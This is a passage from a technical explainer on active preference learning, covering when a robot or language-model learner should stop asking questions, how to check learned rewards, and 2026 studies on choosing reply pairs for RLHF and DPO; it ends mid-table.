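The best arrangement depends on how fast the computer is, how much people differ, how serious a mistake would be, and how long the robot will serve the same person.

| Situation | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|
| One person answers, and each update takes a minute | Batches of about five to ten, with smaller ones at the start |
| One person answers, and each update takes a second or two | One question at a time |
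| Many people want the same thing | Large batches that they answer together |
| Many people want different things | A starting belief based on other people, then a few personal questions |
| The robot is already at work, and its mistakes are cheap and easy to notice | Corrections, with an occasional question about untested features |
| Early mistakes could be dangerous | Questions or corrections in a simulator before the robot moves |
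| The person's wishes change for good | Single questions or corrections, with a discount on old evidence |
| The person's wishes switch with the circumstances | Linked questions and separate weights for each mood |
| A user wants one good reply from a language model | A few comparisons among replies the model has already written |

Several rows may apply to the same owner at different times. For example, a household robot could start with a belief based on other households and ask a few on-screen questions about the preferences that vary most between people. It could then start work and learn from corrections, with a mild discount such as 0.95. If several corrections in a row contradicted its belief, it could ask a question to find out whether the owner had changed their mind or only wanted something different that day.

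## Deciding when to stop and checking what was learned

Under the answer model, almost every further answer teaches the learner a little more, so there is no natural point at which to stop asking. Most of the experiments described so far used a fixed number of questions, which may be too many for someone whose preferences are clear after five answers and too few for someone whose preferences are harder to learn.

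### When the next question costs more than it teaches

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues give each question Q a cost c(Q), which stands for the person's time or effort. Before each question, the learner computes

r = the highest value of [information gain of Q − c(Q)] among all available questions

If r is zero or more, the learner asks the question with that value. If r is negative, it stops. The proof that this is the right moment to stop is short:

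1. Suppose r is negative, and the learner asks k more questions anyway.
2. The total information is the gain from the first question, plus the gain from the second given the first answer, and so on.
3. Information gain has diminishing returns, so on average earlier answers never make a later question more valuable. The total is therefore at most the sum of what each question would be worth if the learner asked it now.
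4. Each of those gains, minus its cost, is at most r. The k questions together are worth at most k × r, which is negative.
5. If r is zero or more, asking the best question does not lower the expected total, so the learner has no reason to stop.

For example, suppose the learner has to tell the cautious owner from the impatient one and can only ask about the laptop pair with ψ = (1, −1). If every answer favours the cautious owner, the question loses value quickly:

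| Answers so far | Belief in the cautious owner | Gain from asking again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 bits |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.21 bits |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.038 bits |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.005 bits |

At a cost of 0.05 bits per question, the learner stops after two answers.

Step 3 and the 63% guarantee for greedy choice apply only to a list of questions fixed in advance. After the two answers in the example, a third question has a net value of 0.038 − 0.05 = −0.012 bits. But the third answer has a 0.13 probability of contradicting the first two, which would make a fourth question worth 0.21 bits again. A learner that asks the third question, and the fourth only after a contradiction, can expect a net gain of −0.012 + 0.13 × (0.21 − 0.05), or about 0.01 bits, so the rule stopped slightly too early. The rule is still sensible because the loss is small and planning ahead takes far more computing.

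The penalty for asking a question can be subtracted from the information gain only if both are in bits, and few designers could say how many bits ten seconds of an owner's time is worth. They can instead choose how certain the learner should be before it stops, then set the penalty to match. In the example, any penalty between 0.04 and 0.21 bits makes the learner stop at a belief of 0.98 if the answers agree.

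Bıyık and colleagues also worked backwards. Their cost favoured questions that differ mainly in one feature, because these may be easier to interpret:

c(Q) = ε − (largest feature difference) + (second-largest feature difference)

To set the constant ε, the researchers simulated 100 people. For each person, they found the first question at which the alignment score had stayed within a band of 0.02 for three questions in a row, and recorded the ε that would have made r zero at that question. They then used the average of these values for 100 new simulated people. In all four tasks, the learner stopped with nearly the highest possible total of information gain minus cost. A fixed cost of ε for every question gave similar results.

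An ε chosen in this way marks the point at which learning levels off for a typical simulated person, rather than measuring anyone's time, so it is useful only if real people resemble the simulated ones. The features' units also matter, because a two-option answer never gives more than one bit, and large numerical differences in the features can make the cost formula outweigh that information. The study with people did not test the stopping rule, because it gave everyone the same number of questions.

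### Stopping with the wrong answer model

The rule uses the answer model both to update the belief and to estimate what the next answer is worth. Suppose an owner really picks the option that suits her 88% of the time, but the learner assumes a different figure. The next table shows when the learner stops. A lead of 2 means that two more answers have favoured one type of owner than the other.

| Assumed reliability | Cost of 0.05 bits | Cost of 0.001 bits |
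|---|---|---|
| 55% | Never asks a question | Stops at a lead of 17 |
| 88% (correct) | Stops at a lead of 2 | Stops at a lead of 4 |
| 99.3% | Stops at a lead of 1 | Stops at a lead of 2 |

The overconfident learner in the bottom row stops after one answer if each question carries a penalty of 0.05 bits. Its confidence about which type of owner it has is then 99.3%, but it is right only 88% of the time.

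A learner that underestimates how informative its owner's answers are can ask too few questions or too many. It estimates that the first question will yield 0.007 bits, so with the higher penalty per question it asks none. With the lower penalty it asks about 22 questions on average, while a learner with the right model would ask about five.

### Measures that need the true weights

Once the learner has stopped, someone should check the result. The alignment score cannot be used with a real owner, because nobody knows the owner's true weights, and it can mislead even in simulation. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) describe a robot that must trade a short path against a smooth one. The simulated user weights both equally, (0.5, 0.5), and two estimates of these weights are off by the same amount in opposite directions.

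| Estimate | Alignment | Reward lost on the way to one goal | Reward lost on the way to another goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

The two estimates have the same alignment, although one loses more than six times as much reward as the other on the first route. Measuring the lost reward directly shows this difference, but testing only on the first route would lead to choosing the estimate that does worse on the second.

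Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that both problems can be arbitrarily bad. However close the alignment is to 1, as long as it falls short, the lost reward has no upper limit. And a good score in one scene guarantees nothing about another. The first theorem sounds worse than it is for a real robot. Let w and φ be the person's weights and the features of the best trajectory, and w′ and φ′ the estimate and the features of the trajectory it leads to. Because that trajectory scores highest under w′,

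lost reward ≤ (w − w′)·(φ − φ′)

If a robot's speed and clearance are bounded, φ − φ′ is bounded too, so a small enough error in the weights can cause only limited harm.

To see how common the problems are, researchers drew 100 random weight vectors and treated each as a possible estimate of each of the others. Alignment and reward correlated only weakly on average, at 0.41 for the path-planning robot and 0.45 for both a simulated car and an arm serving drinks. For individual users and scenes, the correlation ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. Reward in one scene correlated with reward in others at an average of 0.44, 0.48 and 0.80 on the three tasks.

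The car's correlation of 0.48 is well below the 0.92 that Wilde, Kulić and Smith found in 2020 for path errors on their first car task, so the correlation probably depends a good deal on how the experimenter draws the scenes and weights. Random vectors also differ from those a learner reaches after 30 good questions. The study therefore supports testing in several scenes, as Wilde and Alonso-Mora recommend, more than it shows how misleading alignment is at the end of a session.

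### Predicting answers the learner has not seen

With real people, the learner can set aside some questions, predict the answers and count how many predictions are right. The designer should draw these test questions at random, ideally from trajectories like those the robot will use. If the learner picks them by information gain, it tends to choose questions whose answers it can't predict, so it may get only about half of them right however much it has learned. The test also shouldn't include answers the learner has already used, because its weights already fit them.

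If the system predicts 17 of 20 answers correctly, its measured accuracy is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's formula, runs from about 64% to 95%. This rules out guessing but leaves the true accuracy uncertain. With 85 correct out of 100, the interval would narrow to 77% to 91%, but few people would answer 100 questions just to test the system.

Even 20 test questions are a lot, because an owner willing to answer 40 questions would use half of them on the test. The learner can add the answers to its belief afterwards, but random questions usually teach it less than chosen ones would have.

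The owner's own mistakes also limit the score. If she picks the option that suits her 88% of the time, even the true weights predict only 88% of her answers, so 17 out of 20 could be the best score to expect. Asking some questions twice helps estimate this limit. If her mistakes are independent, someone who is right 88% of the time gives the same answer both times 79% of the time.

The difficulty of the test questions also affects the score. If most random pairs contain one obviously bad trajectory, even very rough weights will score well. Wilde and Alonso-Mora warn that measures based on prediction depend on the set of test questions for this reason, so scores of 85% on one task and 75% on another are weak evidence that the robot learned the first task better.

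Counting right and wrong predictions ignores how confident the learner was in each one. The log-likelihood accounts for this by summing the logarithms of the probabilities the learner gave to the actual answers. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) notes that computing the log-likelihood does not require the true weights, but that its value has no direct meaning and is better suited to comparing methods than to judging one robot.

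### Letting the person judge the behaviour

An owner cares about what the robot does, so the most direct check is to let it plan with the learned weights and show her the result. Bıyık and colleagues did this by asking people to compare two trajectories, each optimised for one set of learned weights. The check takes one judgement per scene, and a handful of scenes can uncover a gross error, but they can't show that errors are rare. If the robot's behaviour were acceptable in only 55% of scenes, the owner would still accept five in a row one time in 20.

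*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raises two objections to this kind of check. The behaviour depends on both the reward and the planner that optimises it, so a poor planner can make good weights look bad. The check also relies on human approval, as the training data did, so mistakes in the two tend to coincide. An owner who could not see how close the cup came to the laptop during the questions will not see it from the same camera angle during the check. Showing the movement from another angle, or on the real robot with an empty cup, would help.

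The check should also include training a new policy from scratch on the learned reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that researchers mostly judge a learned reward by the policy that trained alongside it. Some rewards that pass this test fail to train a new policy. For a robot that plans its movements, the equivalent is to plan again from new starting points and in new scenes.

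Another option is to ask the person about whole patterns of behaviour instead of single movements. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a metric that compares a person's preferences over distributions of trajectories with the preferences a reward function implies. An owner might prefer a robot that is always a little slow to one that is usually quick but sometimes spills the coffee, and comparing two single trajectories can't reveal that preference.

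### What can go wrong, and how it shows

A poor score on any of these checks can have several causes, which the signs below help to narrow down. The effort figures are rough estimates based on the counting arguments and experiments described earlier, and they assume that the rest of the method works.

| Failure | How it shows | Remedy | Cost in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature is missing or has the wrong shape | Errors level off, although the person answers repeated questions the same way | Write another feature, or let a network learn one | At least two for a written feature, about 100 for a learned one |
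| Answers are contradictory or biased | Frequent cycles, or errors that all lean one way | Model the bias, or ask for rankings | One per cycle check, more to fit the bias |
| The noise level is wrong | Confident predictions fail too often, or hesitant ones rarely fail | Learn the noise level with the weights | A few, including some repeats |
| The questions never vary a feature | The belief about its weight is as wide as at the start | Ask about that feature alone | One to three per feature |
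| The robot exploits an error in the reward | Its plans lie far outside anything the person has compared | Ask about the plan, or restrict the planner | One per plan, or none |

### Preferences the features cannot express

When the person cares about something the robot does not measure, her choices look random to it. To test for this, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) multiplies the reward in the answer model by a confidence β, which is 0 for a person who acts at random and large for one who makes few mistakes. The robot learns β together with the weights. If β is low for every possible set of weights, none of them explains the person's behaviour.

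In one study, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. When they kept the cup away from a laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights, because distance from the laptop was one of the features it could weigh. Distance from the person's body was not one of those features, and the robot's confidence was low throughout when people kept the cup away from themselves.

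The test failed in a third version. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. The test can overlook a missing feature that varies with a known one, and can detect it only in scenes where the two vary separately.

For a push during a movement, the robot can't work through every combination of weights and confidence in time, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. The robot calculates the weakest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual one:

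estimated β ∝ 1 / (actual push² − weakest sufficient push²)

Suppose a push of strength 3 would have been enough. If the person pushes with strength 3.2, the difference between the squared strengths is 10.24 − 9 = 1.24. If she pushes with strength 5, mostly sideways, the difference is 25 − 9 = 16, and the robot's confidence that it has understood the push is about 13 times lower. In that case, she was probably trying to change something else. The robot changes its weights less when its confidence is lower.

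In a study with another 12 people, the robot carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, it lacked the feature that people had to correct. In those tasks, regret was significantly lower when the robot estimated its confidence than when it treated every push as informative (p = 0.001). Estimating confidence made no difference when the robot had the feature. People noticed less unintended learning with the confidence estimate, but they did not find that the robot did the task closer to the way they wanted. This makes sense, because the method only limits the damage from a missing feature until a designer adds it.

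A feature with the wrong shape produces similar signs. In simulations for *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a weighted sum stopped improving while it still got more than 10% of preferences wrong, whereas a Gaussian process kept improving. A designer can easily mistake this plateau for the effect of unreliable answers, since in both cases some errors remain however many questions the person answers. The designer can tell which is the cause by repeating a few questions after the person has had time to forget her first answers.

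### People who do not follow the answer model

The answer model assumes that a person has one score for each option and makes random errors when answering. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical account of preference learning for language models, describes two ways real answers violate this assumption. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because they compare each pair on a different attribute. No reward function can agree with all three answers. When several people answer, the learner cannot determine from pairwise comparisons which types of people there are and how common each is, so it needs rankings of at least three options.

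One cycle is weak evidence of the first problem. The cautious owner, whose rewards for the three laptop trajectories are 7, 5 and 4.5, follows the answer model perfectly and still produces a cycle 8% of the time through ordinary slips. Four cycles in ten such triples would be much stronger evidence. If the learner has already asked about two of the pairs, the check takes only one more answer.

Researchers disagree about how much harm a wrong model of a person's answers does. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a very small bias in the model can cause an arbitrarily large error in the learned reward if an adversary designs the bias. They also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so each improvement to the model lowers the largest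 possible error in the reward. The second result is more relevant to a household robot because its owner is not an adversary.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that if answers depart from the standard model at all, the number of random comparisons needed for n options jumps from roughly n log n to roughly n²/γ², where γ is the size of the departure. This should not worry a designer much. The second formula requires more comparisons as the departure shrinks, which makes sense if the aim is to map the departure itself, but a robot only has to find a trajectory its owner likes. The result also applies to long lists of options compared at random, not to a few weights learned from well-chosen questions.

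Systematic bias is a more practical concern. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with several kinds of bias and compared a learner that knew the kind with one that assumed the standard model. Assuming the wrong model did far more damage than the biases themselves. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a better one. A learner using the standard model infers that the distant reward can't be much better, but a learner that knew she was short-sighted would not. An owner who judges a video of the robot by its first few seconds could mislead a learner in the same way. Showing shorter clips could help without requiring more answers.

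A wrong noise level is the easiest error in the answer model to detect and fix. Suppose a learner gives each of its 20 test predictions a probability of 0.99 and gets three wrong. If those probabilities were correct, three or more errors would happen in about one in 1,000 such tests. The learner should then treat the noise level as another unknown. Bıyık and colleagues tried this with δ, the smallest difference in reward that a person notices, for 100 simulated people with δ between 0 and 2. Learning was slower than when the learner knew δ, but still faster than with forced choices. They also describe how to learn the overall noise level in the same way.

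### Features that never vary

If both trajectories in every question pass the laptop at the same distance, ψ is zero for clearance, and no answer can change the belief about clearance's weight. The learner may still predict new answers very well, because random test questions from the same pool don't vary clearance either, but it fails when the robot works in a room where distances differ. A designer can find such gaps by comparing the spread of each weight in the final belief with its spread at the start.

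People giving demonstrations may also neglect features they care about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe in *Robots That Know What to Ask* that people control the features they attend to, so these vary little between demonstrations, while neglected features vary widely. Their program compares each feature's variance with its variance in simulated trajectories that do or do not optimise that feature. When a feature varies widely, the variance alone doesn't show whether the person neglected it or doesn't care about it, so the program names the feature and prompts the person for new demonstrations. The test may miss a neglected feature that never had room to vary, such as the distance to an object at the far edge of the table, because its variance is also low.

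In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replace the extra demonstrations with comparisons. They keep what the demonstrations revealed about the well-taught features, make the starting belief flat for neglected ones, and concentrate it near zero for features that a language model classifies as irrelevant. Choosing questions by information gain then targets the neglected features without further instruction. In simulation, with few questions, this was up to 30.8% better than starting from the uncorrected belief. In their user study, correcting the belief and telling people what to look at each helped significantly.

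Telling people what to look at also changes the answer model, because the learner then assumes that they ignored everything else. If a person is told to look at the distance from her body but picks a trajectory because it keeps the mug upright, the learner will wrongly attribute her choice to distance. The safest questions use pairs of trajectories that differ in the neglected feature and hardly at all in the rest.

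### Plans that exploit errors in the reward

A planner searches for the trajectory with the highest learned reward, so it tends to find trajectories whose learned reward is too high. Suppose the laptop's owner has compared only movements between 0.1 and 0.3 metres per second, and the learned weights are (3, 1), which predict all her choices. The best trajectory she saw scores 7. If nothing limits the speed, the planner may choose a trajectory that passes 5 centimetres from the laptop at 2 metres per second, which has features (0.5, 20) and a score of 21.5. She liked a little more speed within the range she saw, but the weighted sum keeps rising with speed outside that range.

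Held-out questions from the old range would not reveal this. The warning sign is a plan whose features or predicted reward lie far outside anything the person has judged. The learner can ask her to choose between that plan and the 7-point trajectory. It would predict about a one-in-two-million chance of her choosing the 7-point trajectory, so a single answer is enough to expose the error. That answer may not be enough to fix the error, because no single weight for speed can represent "faster, but only up to a point". In that case the designer has to change the feature. Keeping the planner within the range of the trajectories she has compared requires no answers, but it also rules out any good behaviour beyond that range.

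When a neural network computes the reward, a designer cannot find the error by reading a list of weights. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examines such networks by using saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that affect the reward most, and by altering inputs to see how the reward changes. It finds that learned rewards sometimes rely on surprising cues. McKinney and colleagues found that whether a reward can train a new policy from scratch may depend on the network's design and the trajectories in the training data. Checking for both problems takes computing time but no more answers from the person unless the designer finds something wrong.

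## Choosing questions for neural reward models and language models

A robot that learns four weights can represent its belief with 1,000 sample weight vectors. Language models usually learn from a reward model that is a neural network with up to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The network scores replies to requests. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and developers fit the reward model to their choices using the same answer model as for robots. The developers then train the language model to write replies that score highly.

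Nobody knows how to sample reliably from a probability distribution over billions of parameters, so the learner needs a rougher estimate of its uncertainty. The replies that people compare also change during training, because the language model being trained writes them. After people have answered a few thousand questions, the model writes better replies than it did at the start, and comparisons of its old replies become less relevant.

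What counts as "few" answers is also different here. Fitting a model to one user's request can take ten comparisons, but a model that serves many people on any subject needs thousands. If a person takes a minute to read two replies and choose one, 20,000 comparisons take about 333 hours and 200,000 take about 3,333.

### Measuring uncertainty by disagreement

A common substitute for a belief is an ensemble, a group of networks that train on the same kind of answers but start from different random settings. They tend to agree about pairs that resemble the ones people have judged and to disagree about unfamiliar ones. The learner asks about the pair on which their predictions vary most. Here is how four networks might predict the chance that the first reply wins:

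| Pair of replies | Predictions of the four networks | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits |
| One obviously better | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Slight disagreement | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.03 bits |
| Strong disagreement | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |

The last column is the information gain from the usual formula, with the networks treated as four equally likely sets of weights. Ranking these pairs by variance gives the same order. A rule based only on how close the average prediction is to 0.5 would share the weakness of volume removal, because it would not distinguish the first row from the fourth.

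The networks in an ensemble may still share a mistake if they have the same design and similar data. They then agree on the wrong answer, so choosing questions by their disagreement won't target that mistake.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was an early demonstration that comparisons can train neural networks on complex tasks. People compared clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers chose pairs of clips on which their reward models disagreed. Training took about 700 comparisons for the robot tasks and about 5,500 for the games. Choosing pairs at random worked better on some tasks, and the researchers called their selection rule a crude approximation.

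Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training did more harm. In Pong, it sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not score any, because the reward network had learned only from early play. The first large test of this approach therefore suggested that continuing to ask questions during training matters more than picking the most uncertain pair.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), the method Hejna and Sadigh later compared theirs with, improved the candidate pairs and made more use of each answer. Before asking any questions, the simulated robot seeks out unfamiliar situations so that the first pairs show varied behaviour. Whenever the reward network changes, the program rescores all the robot's past experience so that the robot can learn from it again. Choosing pairs by uncertainty helped on a harder walking task but not on simpler ones.

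### Four ways to use the same choices

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind have since reported a much larger saving in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model that had been trained on ordinary text and example replies but not yet on comparisons. They grouped 200,000 different training requests, on subjects such as writing, coding and maths, into batches of 64. For each request, a labeller chose between two replies.

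The labeller was another reward model, based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scored both replies, used the standard answer model to convert the scores into the probability of choosing each reply, and drew a choice at random with those probabilities. The researchers then used the labeller's probabilities to measure each trained model's win rate against the starting model on 1,000 new requests, where 50% means no improvement.

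They compared four procedures:

| Procedure | Which model writes the replies | When training happens | Which two replies the labeller sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Once, after all the choices | A random pair |
| Periodic | The most recently retrained model | From scratch, after every 400 batches | A random pair |
| Online | The current model | After every batch | Two of 16, at random |
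| Information-directed exploration | The current model | After every batch | The two of 16 with the most disagreement |

The periodic procedure retrains after every 25,600 choices, so it is the same as the offline one until the first retraining. Retraining more often improves the result, but each round trains both models from scratch. The online procedures instead adjust the existing models a little after each batch, for a total of 3,125 updates over 200,000 choices.

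### The small constant

The online procedures train the language model on pairs of replies. For each pair, the reward model estimates the probability p that the first reply would beat the second. The training signal for the first reply is

signal = p − ½ + ε

where ε is a small positive constant. A positive signal makes the reply more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. The program also uses the pair in reverse order, so the second reply gets ½ − p + ε.

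Suppose p is 0.7. Without the constant ε, the signals are +0.2 and −0.2. If ε is 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15, so the program raises the probability of the better reply more strongly than it lowers that of the worse one. A separate term keeps the language model close to a moving average of its recent versions.

Without the constant, the model improved for a while and then got much worse. Asghari and colleagues tried two ordinary remedies, going back to an earlier version and making smaller updates, but both gave lower win rates than the constant. They don't explain why the constant works. One plausible reason is that lowering the probability of one reply can also lower the probability of similar text, some of it good, and the constant limits this damage.

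The reward model also provides more training pairs for each choice. For every pair the labeller judges, the program trains the language model on that pair and on three others that only the reward model has scored. One consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to the same request, and the other two are similar high-low pairs from a new request. When Asghari and colleagues updated the language model directly from the choices, without a reward model, they got some improvement over offline training, but much less than with a reward model.

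### How disagreement picks the pair

For information-directed exploration, the program needs an ensemble, but training 100 networks of 9 billion parameters would be far too expensive. The ensemble's members therefore share one large network, called the backbone, and differ only in small networks attached to its output. The reward according to member z is the sum of three parts:

reward = main estimate + fixed random network z + trained network z

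The fixed network gives each member an arbitrary offset, which the trained network learns to correct wherever there are choices to learn from. On replies unlike any in the data, the offsets remain, so the members' predictions differ. These extra parts add less than 5% to the parameter count.

Sixteen replies form 120 pairs. The program computes the variance of the 100 members' predictions for each pair and sends the pair with the highest variance to the labeller. In one example, the request was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

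These examples come from a reward model that had not yet learned from any choices. At that stage its members are random functions, which generally differ more on replies with different meanings than on near-copies. The rule therefore favours variety at first, much like the batch methods that keep questions far apart, and the labeller's choices influence it only as they come in.

The ensemble members share a backbone, so if it represents two replies in exactly the same way, every member gives them the same score and the program never asks people to compare them, even if people would care about the difference. This is the neural counterpart of a missing feature. Asghari and colleagues suggest modelling uncertainty deeper inside the reward model as future work.

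### What the tenfold gain consists of

Information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that the offline procedure reached with 200,000. The comparison changes two things at once, because the offline procedure trains only at the end and uses random pairs.

The online procedure trains after every batch but has the labeller judge random pairs. It did much better than offline training, so a good part of the gain doesn't depend on choosing questions. Information-directed exploration did better still. It also uses a slightly more complex output network for its main estimate, but this did not help the other procedures. The tenfold figure measures the combined effect of training online, choosing pairs and changing the network. Asghari and colleagues show the gap between the online procedure and information-directed exploration only as curves on a graph. They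 don't state how many choices the online procedure needed to match 200,000 offline ones, so we can't tell from their figures whether choosing pairs halved the number of labels or saved only a few.

Their most striking number is a forecast. They fitted a curve to each procedure's win rates, where n is the number of choices:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

The constant a is the number of choices at which the fitted win rate is 50%, and b sets how fast the win rate then approaches 100%. They extend the curves to project that a million choices with information-directed exploration would match a billion choices offline.

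The forecast of a thousandfold gain depends heavily on the ratio between the two values of b. For the gain to grow from the measured value of about 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.5, the gain at a million choices would be about 70, and if the two values were equal, it would stay at 10. The forecast also assumes that both curves keep their shape far outside the tested range, and it extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 training requests.

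The labeller was also easier to learn from than people would be. Its choices followed the learner's answer model exactly and reflected a single reward function, while real labellers disagree with one another, get tired and make related mistakes. Asghari and colleagues argue that because the labeller is much larger than the Gemma model, its choices are complex enough for the results to carry over to people. Their argument answers the concern that the task was too simple, but it does not account for human error.

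Other researchers can't easily check the result because the requests come from an internal collection and Asghari and colleagues don't report the value of the constant ε. They write that they did not aim to provide enough detail for others to reproduce the work.

### Pairs with a clear difference

Much of the other work from 2026 is easier to inspect. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing pairs of replies, and its code and data are public. For each request, 30 language models from 12 families wrote a reply. An ensemble with a shared backbone estimated each reply's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate, and the method being tested then picked two replies. A large language model scored both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed the instructions, and the reply with the higher average was treated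 as the preferred one.

The rules differ in what they look for. Suppose there are only four replies:

| Reply | Estimated reward | Uncertainty (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. With a margin of one standard deviation on each reward, reply 3 could beat reply 4 with a probability anywhere from 0.38 to 0.92, the widest range of any pair, so InfoMax picks those two. Double Thompson sampling looks for the best replies. It draws a plausible reward for every reply and picks the reply with the highest one, then repeats the draw to pick the second reply, so it usually picks replies 1 and 2.

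Melikidze and colleagues introduced two rules for finding pairs of replies with a large difference in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest optimistic estimate of the chance that one reply beats the other, which in this example means replies 1 and 4. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) picks the highest-scoring reply from one random draw and the lowest-scoring reply from another. It usually picks the same two replies, but sometimes includes reply 3.

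They then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on each set of pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and separately trained a reward model. The table shows how much the scores rose, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Language model, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
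| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Large model against small model, no judging | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Differences below 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model may be due to chance. Both new rules clearly beat random selection with the same number of labels. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, they also produced better language models than random selection did with 60,000. The reduction in labels was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on a complete set collected without active selection.

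InfoMax is the closest of these rules to the information-gain methods for robots, and it did worse than random selection for the language model. For the reward model, its lead could have been due to chance. The likely reason is that the pair that most reduces uncertainty may not be a good training example. DPO relies on the contrast between the preferred and rejected replies, so the model learns little about how to write well from two replies that are about equally good or both poor.

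The method in the last row of the table uses no judgements. It automatically counts the reply of a model with 32 billion parameters as better than that of a model with 0.6 billion from the same family. It still produced the best language model, but it did much worse with two other training methods and made a poor reward model, so it does not replace judgements in general. If test scores can rise this much without judgements, though, they are a weak measure of how well a method learns what people want. DRTS's lead over random selection also calls for caution, because more than half of it came from one of the four tests, AlpacaEval 2.

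### Pairs that are nearly tied

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* recommends nearly the opposite kind of pair. Its reward model is a weighted sum again, but the features come from a language model whose own parameters stay fixed. For each pair, the learner estimates the difference in reward and a margin of error, then scores the pair by

score = margin of error − size of the estimated difference

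Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 3 with a margin of 2, and another has 0.2 with a margin of 0.8. The first pair's difference almost certainly lies between 1 and 5, so the better reply is already clear, and the pair scores −1. The second pair scores 0.6 because either reply could still be better. A rule based only on uncertainty would choose the first pair, because its margin is larger.

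The paper gives an example in which this saves many labels. Suppose there are 100 weights, each pair reveals only one of them, and the differences are 1 for 99 pairs and 0.1 for the last. The number of answers needed to settle a pair is roughly proportional to 1/difference², so the last pair needs about 100 times as many as each of the others. If one unit of labelling settles one of the easier pairs, a learner that spreads its questions evenly needs about 100 × 100 = 10,000 units, while one that stops asking about settled pairs needs about 100 + 100 = 200.

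The goal in this theory is to predict the winner of every pair correctly, so near-ties are the hardest and most important cases. They matter least to someone who only wants good replies, since either reply will do, and people are also most likely to guess on them. So this rule doesn't contradict those of Melikidze and colleagues. A designer has reason to ask about close pairs when they need an accurate ranking of similar replies, and about clear pairs when they want to improve a language model with DPO.

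The experiments used existing human choices from a public dataset about helpful and harmless replies, with features from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The new rule selects questions using a score that combines uncertainty with closeness to a tie. Over 50 random splits of the data, it led to more accurate predictions of held-out choices than random selection and four other rules. Selecting by uncertainty alone worked well early but then improved slowly, while selecting only near-ties started slowly and caught up later.

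The resulting reward models also chose better replies from sets of eight, as judged by two larger reward models. This lead was less certain, because some confidence intervals included zero. The preference labels are the only ones from people in the 2026 studies covered here, but people had recorded their choices beforehand. Nobody tested whether they would find the selected pairs harder to judge.

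### Selection combined with labels from the model itself

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) used far fewer labels, 300 per round for four rounds. The tasks were maths and physics problems with one correct answer, so the labels concern correctness more than taste. The language model answered each problem eight times. A reply with the most common final answer became the provisional winner, and a reply with the rarest became the loser.

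The program sends the labeller the 150 pairs on which the model's answers varied most. It sends another 150 on which the model answered consistently but the problem is unlike those it has already solved correctly, since the model may be repeating the same mistake. The labeller is GPT-5, which has the correct answers. The model trains on the remaining consistent pairs without any check, and it also writes new problems for itself.

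With equal numbers of labels, the full method beat random selection on all three subjects with both language models. But the random version trained on 300 pairs per round, while the full method trained on roughly 900 to 1,400 with the Llama model, most of which GPT-5 did not check. Xu and colleagues also ran their method without the unchecked pairs and new problems, which isolates the effect of the choice of questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 after 1,200 labels.

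| Method | School maths | Competition maths | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Random selection | 34.6 | 12.1 | 9.6 |
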